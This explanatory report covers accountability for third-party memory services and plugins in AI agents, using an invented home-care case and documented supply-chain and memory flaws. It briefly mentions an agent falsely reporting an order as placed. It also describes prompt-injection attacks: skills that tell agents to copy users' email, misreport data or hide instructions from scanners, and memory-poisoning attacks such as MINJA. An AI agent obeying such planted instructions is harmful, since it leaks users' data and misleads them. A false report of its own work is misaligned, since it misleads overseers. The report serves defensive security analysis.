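# Accountability for third-party memory and plugins in AI agents

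## What third-party memory and plugins do in an agent, and who supplies them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers with text, an agent can also search a database, send an email or place an order, then look at the result and go on to the next step. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide this work into a loop of five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. They warn that a minor error early in the loop can grow over later steps into an action with serious effects.

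The parts of an AI agent often come from several makers. The firm that assembles the agent (the agent developer) may take the language model from one company, the software that keeps information between sessions (the memory) from another, and add-ons that give the agent new abilities (plugins) from a third company or from volunteers. The organisation that uses the agent in its business is the deployer. When such an agent does harm, as some already have, the fault may lie in a part that neither the developer nor the deployer wrote. Makers of ordinary software have long managed third-party parts with component lists, signatures, supplier statements and incident reports. Whether those practices carry over to agents depends on how the third-party parts work.

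### One request through a home-care agent

In this invented case, a home-care company's agent sends elderly customers medicine reminders and orders their supplies. A software firm built the agent for the company using a large model company's language model. The agent stores what it learns about each customer in a memory service that another firm hosts, and it orders supplies through a plugin that the software firm found in a public marketplace.

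Suppose a care coordinator asks the agent to reorder this week's supplies for customer 41 and to remind her about her evening tablets. The model starts with no information about customer 41. Its context window, the text that a model can read at one time, holds the developer's standing instructions and a short description of each plugin. So the agent's software first queries the memory service, filtering by customer number. The service returns the records that match best, in this case her preference for morning deliveries and her allergy to aspirin. Mem0, a company that sells such a service, describes the same sequence, in which the application searches before the model call and decides which of the returned memories go into the prompt.

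The model then writes a request that names the ordering tool and its inputs. It cannot place an order itself, so the software around it runs the plugin and returns the supplier's confirmation to the model as text. The model drafts the reminder and the software sends it. Afterwards, the software passes the conversation to the memory service, which writes new records from it, perhaps noting that customer 41 now needs the larger dressings. The prompt for next week's request will already include that record.

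### What the memory service does

A memory record is usually a sentence or so of plain language. If a user tells an agent "I prefer aisle seats", Mem0 stores "User prefers aisle seats". *Data Agents* (2026) divides the work on these records into extraction, insertion, update, deletion and retrieval. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of the field, has a similar list but adds evaluation and governance, which check that the memory helps the agent and stays safe, private and open to audit.

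Extraction is the step in which a language model reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. On a hosted service, the model usually follows the provider's instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes its default instructions in *How it works*. Under these instructions, the model should keep details that are "explicitly stated or can be logically inferred from the conversation", so a record may contain something that nobody said.

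Mem0 stores the facts in a conventional database, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Retrieval ranks the records by closeness of meaning, shared words and shared names, and returns only the top few, so it can leave out a true and important record. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that orders a spring roll with peanut sauce for a user with a peanut allergy, perhaps because the search didn't return the allergy.

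Services differ most in how they update and delete records. Say customer 41 reports in March that aspirin gives her a rash, and in May that the rash came from a washing powder. Google's service compares new information with what it already holds about the same person and, according to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, deletes a record that the new information contradicts. AWS by default instructs the model to add the new fact and leave the old one unchanged. Cloudflare's service, described in *How Agent Memory works*, keeps both versions but shows the latest. Mem0 used to update and delete automatically but found that this sometimes destroyed information. Since April 2026, under the design in its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the automatic step only adds records, and a developer who wants one corrected or deleted must request that explicitly.

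Neither policy is clearly safer when the memory concerns an allergy. Deletion leaves the model with one clear answer, which is dangerous if the May remark was wrong. Keeping everything preserves the warning, but a person or program must then resolve the contradiction, and Mem0's own test results suggest that this is hard. On BEAM, a benchmark for very long histories, its system scored 64.1 overall on histories of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read) but 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest category. The same redesign gives the agent's own statements equal weight with the user's. If an agent wrongly reports that it has placed an order, it can recall that report as fact weeks later.

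The metadata that helps to filter and route a memory record can also be a model's guess. Before June 2026, a model inferred all the metadata on AWS's long-term records. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes a change that lets the developer's application set a value that passes through unaltered.

### Built in, self-run or rented

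The company that makes an agent's model can also supply its memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that memory in the company's consumer assistant is on by default for individual plans, with sensitive topics off by default, and that administrators control it for organisations. For developers, Anthropic hosts memory stores, which are collections of text documents that an agent reads and writes like files in a folder. The developer can make a store read-only. Each change saves a version for audit, but Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that past versions may disappear after 30 days unless the developer exports them. The service is also ineligible for use under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which would rule it out for many home-care companies' patient records.

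Anthropic also offers the *Memory tool*, which leaves storage under the developer's control. The model generates a request to view, create or delete a file, and the developer's application carries it out. The developer is therefore also responsible for the safeguards: filtering out sensitive data, expiring old files, and refusing any request that reaches outside the memory folder.

Mem0 offers its product in two forms. A developer can run the open-source library, choosing among 25 databases for embeddings and 18 model suppliers, but then has to operate all of it. The alternative is to rent the hosted platform, which uses the same core logic and adds some features. Mem0 documents no contractual support commitment for the platform and advises customers who need one to ask first. When investigating a failure, a developer who runs the library holds the database and can search it, while one who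 rents the platform has only the history that the provider keeps and chooses to expose.

### Skills, MCP servers and extensions

A skill consists mainly of written instructions. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, it is a folder with one required text file and, optionally, scripts and reference material. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads one. At startup, the agent reads every installed skill's name and description. When the model judges a skill relevant to a request, it reads the full instructions, which may direct it to read other files or run a script. The model receives the script's output but not its code. A skill can therefore instruct the model to do anything the agent can do, and its scripts can do whatever the host program permits. An author may list the tools a skill needs, but the format does not require anyone to enforce the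 list. Anthropic's coding agent applies it, while the company's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. It declares each tool with a description and a fixed form of input, so the model can make a narrower range of requests than with a skill, but this does not restrict what the program does with a request. The rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) treat every tool as arbitrary code execution and descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and they require the user's consent before a tool runs. The protocol cannot enforce these rules itself, as its draft specification acknowledges, so the protection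 depends on whoever builds the application.

Extensions are add-ons for one particular product, and that product's maker sets the rules. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT plugins, in 2023 and 2024, were strict. Each plugin could perform only the operations in a declared list, ran on its author's servers, and went through a review before publication. Li and colleagues regard them as the only widely used design that held an add-on to a declared, reviewable set of actions. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because writing one required programming and partly because they could not express long procedures. Skills removed both obstacles, but they also removed much of the control.

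The ordering plugin in the home-care case is a skill made up of a page of ordering instructions and a script that submits orders through the company's account with its supplier.

### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | In the home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The model's behaviour; any built-in memory | Supplies the language model |
| Memory provider | Extraction, ranking, storage, separation between accounts | Hosts the customers' records |
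| Plugin author | Instructions and scripts, including later versions | Wrote the ordering skill |
| Marketplace | Listing, ranking and removal of plugins; any review | Listed the skill without reviewing it |
| Agent developer | Choice of parts, standing instructions, scope of memory searches, what enters the prompt | The software firm |
| Deployer | The agent's tasks, users and accounts; human checks on its actions | The home-care company |

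One firm can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is a model company and, for some customers, the memory provider. Marketplaces often play only a small role. According to Li and colleagues, none of the major skill marketplaces requires a security review or ties publication to a verified identity.

Providers describe the division of duties in their own documentation. Google Cloud takes responsibility for securing the infrastructure and the platform, and assigns to the customer access controls, application security, incident monitoring and compliance with the laws that apply to the customer's use. Neither list covers whether the records are true. This gap is awkward because the provider's model writes a record, the developer's settings determine whose record it is, and the deployer's staff may never see it. A vendor's list also does not settle who is legally responsible, which varies by jurisdiction.

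### Why these parts differ from a code library

Agents gather documents, records and tools while they work, and which ones they gather depends on the model's reasoning at that moment. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a code library, which a programmer names in advance. The name leads to one exact file that anyone can inspect before the program runs. An agent's output can also later become its input, as the dressings record does in the home-care case, so a list of dependencies drawn up beforehand will be incomplete.

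Some of these dependencies are only text, but text can change what an agent does. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which looks after both the skill format and the Model Context Protocol, calls memory "executable influence" because a stored note to always use the production database can turn into an action. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that a customer's name could never run as a command. Skills have no such separation, as Li and colleagues point out, and neither do memory records in a prompt. Labels help somewhat. AAIF reports tests by Shub Argha of the company Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, which is still far too high where medicines are concerned.

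Third-party text matters more when the agent reading it has access to the user's files, accounts and money. This is partly an old problem, since a code library also runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. But the library's user decides beforehand which functions to call, whereas an agent decides as it reads. Li and colleagues find that a single approval when a skill is installed covers every later action in every later session.

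That approval also applies to the skill as a whole, not to a particular version, so it still holds if the author later rewrites the instructions. An MCP server can change its tool descriptions without any software update, and Schneider reports in *Why MCP security is different*, citing Elastic Security Labs, that most client programs do not ask the user for approval again. Pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact reviewed version, deals with this for a folder of skill files but not for memory, which has to keep changing to be useful. A check on the day of installation therefore reveals little about what a memory service will return a month later.

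### The failure in the invented case

One week the memory service answers a query about customer 41 with the allergy record of customer 417. The record reads "User is allergic to latex and has no medicine allergies" and contains no name, so the text gives no sign that it belongs to someone else. The agent orders a cold remedy that contains aspirin and reminds customer 41 to take it. It also replaces her usual gloves and dressings with expensive latex-free ones. The plugin carries out every order exactly as the agent gave it. Customer 41 takes the remedy and goes to hospital with a severe reaction. The supplier will not take back the latex-free products, so the company bears the cost.

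Two causes fit these facts, and they look identical to the home-care company. Memory services often file records under paths that resemble folder names, following a pattern the developer writes. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* advises developers to end each path with a slash, because without one a search for one customer can also match another whose identifier begins the same way. The software firm may have left out the slash, so that "41" matched "417". Or the firm may have written the path correctly and the provider's software mishandled it.

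An investigator would start with the agent's parts. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An attestation is a statement, often signed, that a component or provider has a certain property, for example that a memory service has passed a test of whether it keeps customers' data separate.

The injured woman needs compensation, but she may be unable to prove who in the chain of firms was careless. Strict liability is a duty to compensate that does not depend on proof of carelessness. A party that has paid her may then have recourse, the right to recover some of the money from another responsible party. If the home-care company or the software firm sought recourse against the memory provider, the outcome could depend on that one slash.

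## How compromised plugins have reached agents

Unlike the home-care case, in which nobody meant any harm, most of the plugin failures on record were deliberate attacks. An attacker altered a component or published a fake one, and it reached agents, or the people who build them, through the usual distribution channels. Most of those channels also carry ordinary software, and attackers had already used them for years to target it.

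### Four failures in ordinary software

Most programs contain packages, pieces of ready-made code that volunteers or firms publish in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave control of his npm package event-stream, which he no longer used, to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The package had around two million downloads a week. npm's rules allowed the handover, and nothing alerted the package's users to it. The new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, and in October added code to the second package to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet program, Copay. The code did nothing in other programs, so ordinary testing would have missed it. About six weeks later, a student traced an odd warning message to the code. Copay's maker had to release a clean version and tell customers to move their money to new wallets.

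Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence, broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. This system turns the company's own source code into a finished product, and the intruders used it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way in. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that SolarWinds had shipped the file. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update from the spring of 2020 onwards, and the intruders went on to break into about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. The backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye, itself a customer, found it while investigating a break-in to its own network. Customers paid for their own clean-up, and SolarWinds later settled a shareholders' lawsuit for $26 million.

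Log4Shell was an accidental flaw, present since 2013, in Log4j, a free library that records events in Java programs. Anyone who could get a certain kind of text into a program's log could run their own code on its server. A researcher at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw in November 2021, and the library's volunteer maintainers soon had a fix. But many organisations could not tell which of their systems contained Log4j, because it usually came inside another component. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

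xz is a compression tool found in nearly every Linux system, and its one maintainer was short of time. An attacker calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust by contributing useful work, and other accounts, probably false, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. In February 2024 Jia Tan, by then a co-maintainer, released a version with a backdoor. Part of the backdoor was only in the release file, so people who read the public source code would not have seen all of it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Most Linux users never received the bad version, and nobody has reported a victim.

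All four components came from their rightful publishers, so a check of the name and the signature would have passed every one of them.

### postmark-mcp, an impostor

Checking the publisher would have helped in the first well-known case involving an agent. Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' applications, offered an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send mail. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. In a statement reported by Paubox, Postmark said it had no connection with the package. Version 1.0.16 of the package added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. The agent could not detect this because the tool reported only that the message had been sent.

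The security company Koi found the line after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and suggests that users had trusted it for months. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says the package was published on 15 September and the bad version two days later. If those dates are right, users had hardly any time to build up trust in the package and probably trusted it mainly because of its familiar name. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September, nine days after the bad version.

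npm controlled the step that failed, because it let a stranger publish under another company's product name. The cost fell on the users, who had to remove the package and replace any password or key that had passed through their email. The developer answered Koi's questions with silence and deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations but left every installed copy running, and it also removed evidence that an investigator would want.

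### The Postman server and the npm worm

Postman, an unrelated company with a similar name, makes tools for testing the interfaces between programs. It publishes an official MCP server on npm. In November 2025 a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, infected that server and several hundred other npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and keys and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to release infected versions of the developer's own packages.

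The server had the right name and publisher, but the version was infected. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe as long as they did not update. The worm ran during installation, before any agent had called a tool, so requiring the user's consent before each tool call would not have stopped it. Security firms raised the alarm within hours, partly because thousands of stolen keys were appearing in public. Everyone who had installed an infected package then had to replace their credentials, including people who did not use AI.

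### Vercel and an employee's AI tool

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites for software developers, disclosed a break-in that began at another company, Context.ai. A Vercel employee had signed up for one of Context.ai's AI tools with a work Google account and given it broad permissions. Intruders who had compromised Context.ai used that connection to take over the employee's account. From there they reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' settings, including keys to other services. Vercel told those customers to replace the keys.

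This route does not require a malicious file. The tool was probably doing what its maker intended, and no component on Vercel's machines had changed, so scanning for malware or checking signatures would have found nothing. The weak point was a standing permission that Vercel could have restricted centrally and the employee could have refused. But the customers who had to replace their keys had no reason to know that Context.ai existed.

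### Skills that turn bad, and skills that start bad

Attackers moved to skills soon after skills became popular. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) traces the first coordinated campaign to February 2026, when the research group OpenSourceMalware documented more than 30 malicious skills targeting users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. By that month, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had already analysed 314 skills that a single publisher on the marketplace ClawHub consistently used to deliver malware.

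By August, some attackers had begun cloning existing skills and adding code to steal credentials only later, according to findings from the security firm Zenity reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. They copied an identity, as in the postmark-mcp attack, and delayed the malicious code, as in the event-stream attack. A reviewer would have been right to approve the clone on its first day. The delay works well against skills because, as the previous section explained, a user's approval usually covers later versions too.

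VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives the largest published count of what malicious skills contain. The company analysed 35,878 skills that people had submitted to it and classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code and instead carried the attack in their documentation, as plain-language instructions to the agent.

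One of these skills offered help with sales emails. It ended with an instruction to copy every message and a spreadsheet of the user's research to an outside address, the same kind of theft as in postmark-mcp but without any code. Another skill looked up health statistics and told the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the data showed. Nothing leaves the user's machine in that case, so software that watches for stolen data would not detect it. A single sentence about quantities could make the ordering skill in the home-care case do similar damage.

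Most of the malicious skills left their instructions in plain view, although the instructions might look routine. VirusTotal found hidden instructions in only 90 of the 6,637. In 56 they came after a long run of blank lines, in 28 they were in a comment that web pages do not display, and in 6 they used invisible characters. VirusTotal calls these counts lower bounds, since it included a skill only when the instruction its system had flagged was itself in the hidden part. One of the 90 was presented as a tool for checking an agent's memory for tampering. Its hidden text instructed the agent to save a line to its own memory, where it would outlast the skill (memory poisoning, which the next section covers). The same file also included a note telling automated scanners that an audit had found it safe.

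Reading a skill before installing it is worthwhile if somebody reads the entire raw file. Automated scanning alone is less reliable than it sounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that a harmless test skill from the security firm AIR got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA.

People tend to send VirusTotal files they already distrust, so the 18.5% figure is not the chance that a marketplace skill is malicious. ESET, another security firm, looked at roughly 900,000 skills and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and a little over 3,000 (about a third of one percent) as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. The two firms may also use different criteria for calling a skill malicious, particularly for skills that consist only of text.

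Paubox reports that the number of malicious skills found in this research rose fivefold between March and May 2026, from around 600 to more than 3,000. But the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 over the same months, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

### The false Claude Code extension

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its marketplace caches extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and users download the cached copies. On 29 October 2026, the cache served an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours.

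Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack back to a supplier. Cursor had been sharing records of coding agents' sessions with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for other firms, and an attacker obtained the access key. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had two breaches that October, the second through a cloud provider it used. A few of the session records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used those to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials, and used one of them to replace the extension in the cache.

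The attack therefore began with session records that agents had left behind. These records resemble what a memory service holds, and a firm that thinks of them as training data may not guard them as carefully as passwords.

Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, reports that the security firm Phorion discovered the backdoor. Users did nothing unusual; Heaton points out that they had the official extension from their editor's official marketplace, and that the editor updated it in the background. Anthropic would not have found a fault by inspecting its own releases, because the copy in Open VSX was clean.

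At first it was unclear who was responsible. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), which appeared the next morning, said the altered version was in Open VSX and raised the possibility that an Anthropic employee's publishing account had been compromised. Some commentators wrote that hackers had breached Anthropic. The company denied this, and Cursor's investigation later confirmed that the altered version had never been in Open VSX. A customer who claimed damages on 30 October might well have sent the claim to the wrong firm.

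The backdoor mostly failed because it needed administrator rights to open a machine to remote login, and on most machines the extension did not have them. It still sent the attacker details of the machine and left scripts behind, so Cursor's *Security notice* warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. Users with signs of infection had to isolate and clean their machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential within reach. Cursor hired outside investigators, replaced the credentials used across its internal systems, rebuilt the marketplace and moved its model traffic away from Fireworks.

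### Downloads, installs and victims

Reports of these cases often treat downloads, installs and victims as the same number. A download is a request for a file, and automated build systems and security scanners make many of them. An install means the file is on somebody's machine, though an agent may never load it. A victim is someone who lost data, money or time to the attack. TechRadar's article on the Zenity findings uses all three terms, with "victims" and "1.7 million downloads" for one family of skills in the headline and "millions of installs" in the summary beneath it.

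Many more people can install malicious software than are known to be harmed by it. In 2025 a fake extension for Cursor, posing as a tool for the programming language Solidity, installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Snyk, a security company, cites more than 50,000 reported downloads and one known victim, a developer who lost about $500,000. Similarly, up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the backdoor, and the intruders used it against roughly one in 160 of them.

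Koi reported that postmark-mcp was downloaded 1,500 times a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national computer emergency team, gives just over 1,643 downloads in all, some of them presumably of the harmless early versions. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day in total. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents the result as a guess, and its account does not confirm any victims.

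Cursor's figure is better founded because the company could count requests for the specific cached files. On 29 October it wrote that at most 5,000 users "were affected", but on 13 November it wrote that at most 5,000 "potentially received" the extension. The later wording is more careful, since a request for the file does not mean that the backdoor ran.

Security vendors supplied most of the numbers in the agent cases, and they sell protection against the attacks they count. Koi's post, for example, ends by describing Koi's own product. But vendors also discovered most of these attacks, often before the marketplace or the software's real maker did, so their reports are still worth considering. Others can usually check the technical findings easily against the file itself, but estimates of how many people were harmed are much harder to check and deserve more doubt.

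### Who was placed to see it

Heaton recommends delaying each update so that others can find problems first. A one-day delay would have kept out the false Claude Code extension and probably the infected Postman server. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which took about nine days to be publicly recorded, or event-stream and xz, which took five or six weeks. SolarWinds would have required a nine-month delay. Delaying updates also postpones urgent fixes such as the one for Log4j, and it depends on someone else running the new version and examining it closely.

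The party that raised the alarm was often an outsider with no duty to look, such as a student, an engineer who noticed a slow login, or a security firm whose software flagged a change in someone else's package. The table lists the party that had the best information at the time, which in most of these cases was a different one.

| Route | Case | Who controlled the step that failed | Who was best placed to see it |
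|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to a new maintainer | event-stream | The old maintainer and npm | npm, which records changes of control |
| Tampering while the product is built | SolarWinds | The vendor | The vendor, by building the product again on a separate system and comparing |
| Flaw in a buried component | Log4Shell | The library's volunteers | Each product's maker, which can find out what it put in |
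| Insider who has earned trust | xz | The original maintainer | Linux distributors, by comparing the release file with the public source |
| Impostor under a known name | postmark-mcp | npm | Postmark, which knows which packages are its own |
| Stolen publishing key | Postman's MCP server | The publisher, which held the key | The publisher, which knows what it has released |
| Permission given to an outside tool | Vercel | The employee and Vercel's account administrators | The administrators, who can list the tools with access |
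| Clone that turns bad later | Skills that Zenity found | The marketplace | The marketplace, which holds the original and every version of the copy |
| Hostile instructions in plain language | Skills that VirusTotal analysed | The marketplace, and whoever installs the skill | The agent developer, who knows what the skill is supposed to do |
| Altered copy in a marketplace | False Claude Code extension | Cursor | Cursor, by comparing its cache with Open VSX |

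## How a memory service can make an agent fail

Most of the plugin attacks worked because somebody had altered or faked a component. A memory service can harm a customer even when nobody has altered its files, because the records it returns change with each conversation. The cause may be a fault in the provider's code or the developer's settings, or a false statement that an outsider got the service to store. The table applies seven causes of failure to the home-care agent.

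| Cause | What the agent does next | What people see | Who had control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access control | Acts on records that a stranger has changed, or finds them gone | Nothing unusual until an order is wrong | The provider, which wrote the server, and the developer, if it left the server within strangers' reach |
| Record returned to the wrong customer | Orders for customer 41 from customer 417's record | A normal-looking order, or another person's private details | Provider or developer |
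| Poisoned record | Relies on a planted statement as if it were an established fact | An ordinary, confident answer | An outsider wrote it; the developer chose which sources the agent saves from, and the provider how it screens them |
| Stale or wrongly merged fact | Sends dressings to last year's address | A delivery that never arrives | The provider, through its update rules, and the developer, who can correct records |
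| Summary that drops a constraint | Orders a cold remedy but not "without aspirin" | An agent that ignores an instruction the customer remembers giving | Whoever wrote the instructions for summarising |
| Failed deletion | Keeps using a record that the customer asked the company to erase | A confirmation, after which the detail turns up again | The provider, though the developer could check |
| Outage | Carries on as if the customer had no history | A generic answer, often with no error message | The provider for the fault, the developer for whether the agent stops |

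In most of these cases the customer cannot tell that anything has gone wrong, because the agent writes just as fluently from a wrong record.

### Failures without an attacker

Mem0's detailed release notes for its open-source library document most of these failures in working code, but a provider that publishes less may have just as many.

In the home-care case, the agent received customer 417's allergies when it asked for customer 41's. Mem0 has fixed several faults that could have had the same effect. Until version 2.2.1, searches of one supported database, Turbopuffer, ignored most types of filter. With another database, PGVector, if a developer supplied the name "alice" where the filter required a list, the library searched for users called a, l, i, c and e. It now reports an error. Until version 2.0.13, an application that updated a record's metadata could move the record into a different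 customer's files.

Some of these faults affected only one of the databases that Mem0 supports, so the same version of the library could be safe for one developer and unsafe for another.

Old facts can come back even after somebody has corrected them. Mem0's add-only design keeps a customer's old address when a new one is added. If the developer deletes the new address, a search may return the old one again. Mem0's *SDK & Tools* describes a May 2026 release that added an option to delete the older records as well, but this option is off by default. A release in June fixed a fault that confused separate people or things whose names began with the same letters, such as Ann and Anna.

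Lost constraints are harder to find because the summary doesn't show that anything is missing. AAIF warns that one agent can leave a summary that omits an important constraint, and the next agent then relies on it. The provider controls the summarizing if its service writes the summary, and the developer controls it if the agent's own software shortens old conversations to save space.

Mem0's command to delete all of a user's memories has at times deleted too little and at times too much. Before version 2.0.15, it removed only the first batch, about 100 records on most databases. Before version 1.0.6, it wiped the entire store, including other users' records. In either case, a customer who asked for erasure could have received a confirmation.

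An outage is most dangerous when it looks like an empty memory. Until version 2.0.14, Mem0's library returned an empty list when a search of the OpenSearch database failed, just as it did when no record matched. An agent checking for allergies would then have found none. Before version 2.2.1, the library also reported some records as saved when the database had rejected them. A developer can make the agent stop when its memory is unavailable, but only if the provider's software reports the error.

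### The Mem0 vulnerabilities

Between May and July 2026, public databases listed several security flaws in software that Mem0 publishes for developers to run themselves. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. Some have two scores because two versions of the scoring system are in use.

Two of the flaws were in version 1.0.0 of Mem0's server. Anyone who could reach the server over a network could create records without logging in, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026). They could also delete any user's records by supplying that user's identifier, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026). A stranger could have added "User has no medicine allergies" to customer 41's file, or removed the aspirin warning.

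The scores of 5.3 and 6.5 look low because the scoring system rates damage to the software and its data. It counts a false record as a limited loss of integrity and leaves out what an agent might do with that record. A company that urgently repaired only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left both of these open.

According to Mem0's setup guide, the open access was partly a matter of configuration. Earlier builds allowed it if the developer had not set an administrator key, whereas newer ones require a login by default. The vulnerability records instead describe version 1.0.0 as having no such controls. The difference would matter in a dispute. On Mem0's account, the provider chose an unsafe default and the developer left it in place. If the vulnerability records are correct, the developer could only have protected the server with measures outside the software.

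CVE-2026-59705, a more serious flaw, affects OpenMemory, a separate component in Mem0's public code. According to VulnCheck's *mem0* (2026), the official record of the flaw, without logging in, anyone could read, change or delete any user's memories, or pause the service for all users. Reading alone can do a lot of damage. In Zorz's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, who runs the memory company Vectorize, describes finding passwords and keys in plain text in the memories of coding agents. A companion flaw exposed the developer's own keys for paid model services, according to *CVE-2026-59706* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

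Mem0 repaired OpenMemory, but the maintainer had confirmed on 6 July that the component was discontinued, according to *CVE-2026-59705*, a page by the security vendor IONIX. Developers who had built on it had to replace it or maintain the code themselves.

Exploiting CVE-2026-49948 requires a valid key, so the likely attacker is an employee, a customer with access, or someone who has stolen a key. NVD's *CVE-2026-49948 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, reports that any key holder could send all of the server's model traffic to a machine of their choice. The change applied to every user and survived restarts. Whoever controlled that machine could read the conversations and, because a model writes the memory records, decide what the agent remembered about them. Users would not notice as long as the substitute machine returned plausible answers.

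| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity | Affected software | Fix | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31245 | Create records | 5.3 | Self-hosted server, up to 1.0.0 | None listed on 23 June 2026; newer builds require a login by default | None reported |
| CVE-2026-31241 | Delete any user's records | 6.5 | Self-hosted server, 1.0.0 | Newer builds require a login by default | None reported |
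| CVE-2026-59705 | Read, change or delete any user's records | 9.3 or 9.8 | OpenMemory, before code change a3154d5 | Code change a3154d5; component discontinued | Demonstration code only, as of 8 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-49948 | Redirect model traffic, with a valid key | 8.6 or 8.1 | Self-hosted server, up to 0.2.8 | Code change ae7f406 | Attack code public; no attack reported |

All four flaws were in software that developers run themselves, and Mem0's hosted platform appears in none of the records. The two flaws in version 1.0.0 concern web addresses that, according to Mem0's interface guide, belong to the self-hosted server and not to the platform. The platform could still have had similar flaws, since outsiders can inspect published code but not a hosted service, and a provider can repair its service without telling anyone. For the self-hosted software, Mem0 had to write each fix and every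 developer then had to install it.

A developer who compared only the version of Mem0's Python library with the records for CVE-2026-49948 and CVE-2026-59705 could wrongly conclude that an installation was safe. The first record mentions version 0.2.8, but the library's release notes go straight from 0.1.118 to 1.0.0, so that number apparently belongs to a different numbering scheme. The second record identifies the fix by a code change, without a release number.

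No victim appears in any of these records. IONIX writes that it is tracking exploitation attempts against OpenMemory but gives no evidence, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed only demonstration code. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-49948* (2026) adds that attack code for the traffic flaw is public. However, victims might not know they were attacked, because the self-hosted server began logging requests only in the release that added the default login. The operator of an older server may have little evidence of who wrote to it.

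### What the poisoning experiments found

An attacker can also poison a memory through its normal inputs. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security firm Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page about travel disruption names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. An agent reads the page and saves the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the agent recommends that company. According to TechRadar, this type of attack has already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) explains that agents routinely save the results of their tools, so a plugin can also be the source of a poisoned memory.

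Early results suggested that such attacks nearly always work. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants records in an agent's memory just by sending queries. It planted records successfully more than 95% of the time and changed later answers in over 70% of cases.

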